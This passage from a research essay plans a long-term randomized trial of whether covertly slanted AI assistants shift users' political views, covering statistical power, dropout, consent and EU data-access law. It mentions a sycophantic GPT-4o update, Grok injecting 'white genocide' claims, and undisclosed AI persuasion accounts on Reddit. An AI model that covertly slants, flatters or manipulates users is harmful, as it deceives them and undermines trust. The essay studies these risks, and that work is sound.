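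Five groups of 4,900 would require 24,500 people to answer the last survey. The researchers would need to recruit about 27,000 people if nine in ten stayed, as in the month-long British trial, or nearly 80,000 if only 31% finished, as in Italy. A similar number of people, over 80,000, took part in the dozens of studies that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran over two years (*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?*, 2026).

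Researchers could recruit far fewer people by slanting half of the assistants one way and half the other. The gap between the two groups would be twice the effect of either slant, and detecting a gap twice as large takes a quarter as many people, or about 1,200 per group. But without an unslanted group, nobody could tell whether both slants worked or only one did.

### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

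If the trial finds no significant effect, an equivalence test can provide evidence of no effect, which an ordinary significance test can't. Before the study, the researchers choose a margin, the smallest effect they would care about. They then test separately in each direction whether the data rule out an effect as large as the margin, which in practice means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* used similar logic for chatbots that only gave information.

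The table gives the number of people per group for 80% power. The last column assumes that the true effect is zero.

| Effect or margin (SD) | To detect it, no first survey | To detect it, first survey correlating 0.8 | To rule it out, first survey correlating 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,600 | 570 | 620 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 2,300 | 2,500 |
| 0.034 | 13,600 | 4,900 | 5,300 |
| 0.02 | 39,200 | 14,100 | 15,400 |

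Kalla's experiment had about 1,050 people per group. If their first answers correlated 0.8 with their last and nobody dropped out, the 90% interval would run from about −0.01 to 0.08 SD. That would rule out an effect of 0.10 SD from eight weeks at that dose, but not one of 0.05. Without adjustment for first answers, the interval would reach 0.11, so an effect of 0.10 could not be ruled out either.

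The two sides are likely to disagree about the margin. Someone who compares the slant with an openly persuasive conversation, at 0.36 SD, might regard anything under 0.10 SD as trivial. Someone worried about a close referendum would want 0.02 SD, which is one percentage point on an evenly split yes/no question. For a year-long trial, 0.05 SD would be a sensible compromise, because the slow-fading versions of the stock model predict roughly twice that. If the trial ruled out an effect of that size after a year of frequent exposure, supporters of the cumulative reading would struggle to explain the result.

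### Dropout, other chatbots and friends

Dropout alone can produce an apparent effect of this size. Suppose 5,000 people have an average rating of 50, and 250 opponents, all with ratings of 20, quit because the slant annoys them. The average among those who stay is 51.6, although nobody has changed their mind. That 1.6-point rise is nearly twice the 0.85 points that 0.034 SD represents on a scale with an SD of 25.

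Comparing people with their own first answers removes most of this error, unless the people who left were also moving away from the assistant's position. It is safest to keep surveying everyone, including those who stopped using the assistant, and to analyze them in their assigned groups. Carrillo and colleagues kept only people who had completed every session, and the DeepMind team excluded anyone who missed a day. Those rules make sense for studying conversations but would be a mistake here.

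Participants will also use other AI assistants. If they put half their questions to a different chatbot, they receive half the dose, and detecting half the effect takes four times as many people. Recruiting people who mostly use one assistant helps, and so does asking each month what else they use.

They will talk to each other as well. Someone in the unslanted group may hear the assistant's argument from their sister, which shrinks the difference between the groups. The remedy is to assign whole households or towns. It is expensive, because people in one town resemble each other and so add less information than the same number of strangers. The required sample grows by a factor of:

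*1 + (m − 1) × ρ*

In this formula, *m* is the number of participants per town and *ρ* is the share of the variation in answers that lies between towns. With 100 people per town and a *ρ* of 0.02, the factor is about 3, which raises the required sample from 4,900 people per group to 14,600.

Assignment by town may justify its cost because it could detect influence that spreads from person to person. Researchers could slant the assistants of one participant in ten in some towns and eight in ten in others, then survey residents who aren't in the study. If those residents' views differed between the two groups of towns, the influence would have spread. None of the AI trials so far could detect such spread, which is a large part of what supporters of the cumulative reading fear.

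A year is also longer than many models stay in service. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behavior rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. A trial that uses one frozen model avoids such changes, but participants may have switched to a better model by the end. If every group gets each update on the same day, the comparison between groups stays fair. The slant may still get stronger or weaker with an update, so the researchers should test every new version with the same set of questions.

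Finally, the average may hide a few people who change a lot. Detecting an effect confined to a tenth of users requires the full 4,900 people within that tenth, or 49,000 per group. Searching through many subgroups afterwards is a poor substitute, since 14 independent tests of traits that make no difference would produce at least one false positive about half the time. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested 14 traits, and two remained significant after they corrected for this: prior knowledge and starting opinion. AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly unfavorable and 3.7 among those who started out fairly favorable, though the latter also had less room to move. A long trial would do better to name two or three subgroups in advance, such as people who ask an AI for advice every day, and recruit extra members of each.

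### Consent to hidden persuasion

People can't give fully informed consent to an influence that works only if they don't know about it. The standard warning is a 2025 study in which Zurich researchers used AI accounts to argue with Reddit users who had not agreed to take part, on a forum whose rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The researchers told the moderators only after collecting their data, and they dropped their plan to publish after a public backlash. Linch calls the study unethical but considers the lack of consent more realistic, because people who use AI to manipulate others won't ask permission either. Linch is right about that, but realism can't justify doing the same thing to 24,500 people for a year.

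Participants could give general consent on a sign-up page explaining that the assistant may sometimes favor one side of a question, and that the researchers will reveal which question at the end. It's hard to know how much this would weaken the assistant's effect. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them reduced the AI's effect on conspiracy beliefs by an estimated 1.8 points out of about 11. The data fitted "no reduction" 6.5 times better than the alternative, although the interval includes a loss of up to 6 points. The warning of bias before political chats with ChatGPT reduced persuasion more. A vague notice that people read months earlier would probably reduce it less than either.

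Researchers could also describe the trial to a separate sample and ask whether they would have objected. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) used such scenarios, asking people to imagine a campaign chatbot that adapts its arguments to change their opinion.

Debriefing conflicts with the last step of the design, the survey six months later. Once participants know about the slant, the survey can't measure how much of the opinion change would have lasted without that knowledge. But if the researchers wait until after the survey to tell them, participants spend those six months holding opinions the study gave them.

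The researchers can at least make the wait less harmful. They can avoid health and any subject due for a vote, and slant equal numbers of assistants each way so that overall opinion should move little. They can also instruct the assistant to make only accurate claims. Costello and colleagues found that this instruction alone made AI far less able to promote conspiracy theories. Anyone who leaves early should get the full explanation immediately. The DeepMind researchers debriefed people who quit partway through, told everyone which version they had used, and let them have their data deleted.

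Explaining the influence to people may not undo it, as the experiments with biased writing tools showed. A conversation presenting the other side is more likely to undo it, and the researchers should survey people afterward to check.

### What companies can test and what European law gives researchers

Only the companies can add a slant to the products people use, or remove one. They decide who receives which version and when, hold years of conversations, and routinely test changes on randomly chosen users. Adding an opinion survey to one of those tests would cost far less than recruiting a new sample. But a company has little reason to publish evidence that its assistant changes users' politics, so outside researchers would need an agreement, before the study starts, that they can publish whatever they find.

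Researchers in Europe will soon have some access to company data, whether or not a company volunteers it. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The additional duties apply by January 2027 and include assessing risks to elections and to users' mental wellbeing.

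Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request data to study these risks and how well OpenAI reduces them. Other researchers can use whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. The research group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

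It is less clear whether the right extends to ordinary chats, which matter most for research on gradual influence. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations never use it. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but nobody has tested that argument yet.

Applicants also face a good deal of work. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure for sharing data. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, requires anyone who asks for personal data to show that they comply with EU privacy law. This requirement matters here because conversations with a chatbot are highly personal. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) describes legal,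 technical and organizational barriers that still hinder such research. Even so, the procedure is an improvement on the earlier situation, when access depended on "voluntary initiatives" by the platforms, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

The law, as quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, requires companies to give vetted researchers data and to explain to regulators how they design and test their algorithms. These provisions don't let researchers run an experiment by ordering OpenAI to give half of its users a different assistant. At most, researchers could get a record of changes that OpenAI made for its own reasons.

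### Cheaper studies

Researchers who don't control the assistant can randomize encouragement to use it. They might, for example, pay a random half of their participants to use a particular chatbot for news. But if payment raises the share of people using it by 20 percentage points, the average effect is diluted to a fifth of the effect on a user, and the study needs 25 times as many people. Detecting an effect of 0.034 SD on users would then take about 122,000 people per group, even with a good first survey.

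A sample of 1,600 people per group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.3 SD on each user. An encouragement study is therefore much better suited to large changes, perhaps in whom people turn to for advice, than to slight shifts in policy views. The payment must also affect opinions only through the chatbot, but paying people to look up news could itself make them more interested in politics.

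Companies often release a new feature to some users before others. When the order is random, which it was not in Baldinger's study of investors, the users still waiting form a control group at almost no cost. The comparison lasts only until everyone has the feature, so a release spread over six weeks can measure at most six weeks of influence. Measuring a year of influence would require persuading a company to withhold the feature from a randomly chosen few percent of users for that long.

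Chatbots sometimes change in ways their developers did not intend. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. The next month Grok, the chatbot on X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, which its developer, xAI, blamed on an unauthorized change to its instructions. Users chose neither change, so those who happened to be using the chatbots at the time make a fairer comparison group than people who seek out a slanted source.

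Nobody had surveyed those users the week before, and a few days is too short for much to build up. Researchers could solve the first problem with a standing panel, surveying a few thousand users of each major assistant every month and putting the same political test questions to the assistants at the same time. With 2,000 users of the assistant that changed and 2,000 users of rival assistants, they could detect a difference of about 0.05 SD.

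The second problem is smaller when a new version leans differently from the old one and stays in service for months. The panel could then follow users' opinions before the change, while the new version is in service, and after the next update, without deceiving anyone. People who prefer Claude to Gemini may still react differently to the same news, so the researchers would want to see opinions shift with the assistants' leanings through several changes, in both directions, before attributing the shifts to the assistants.
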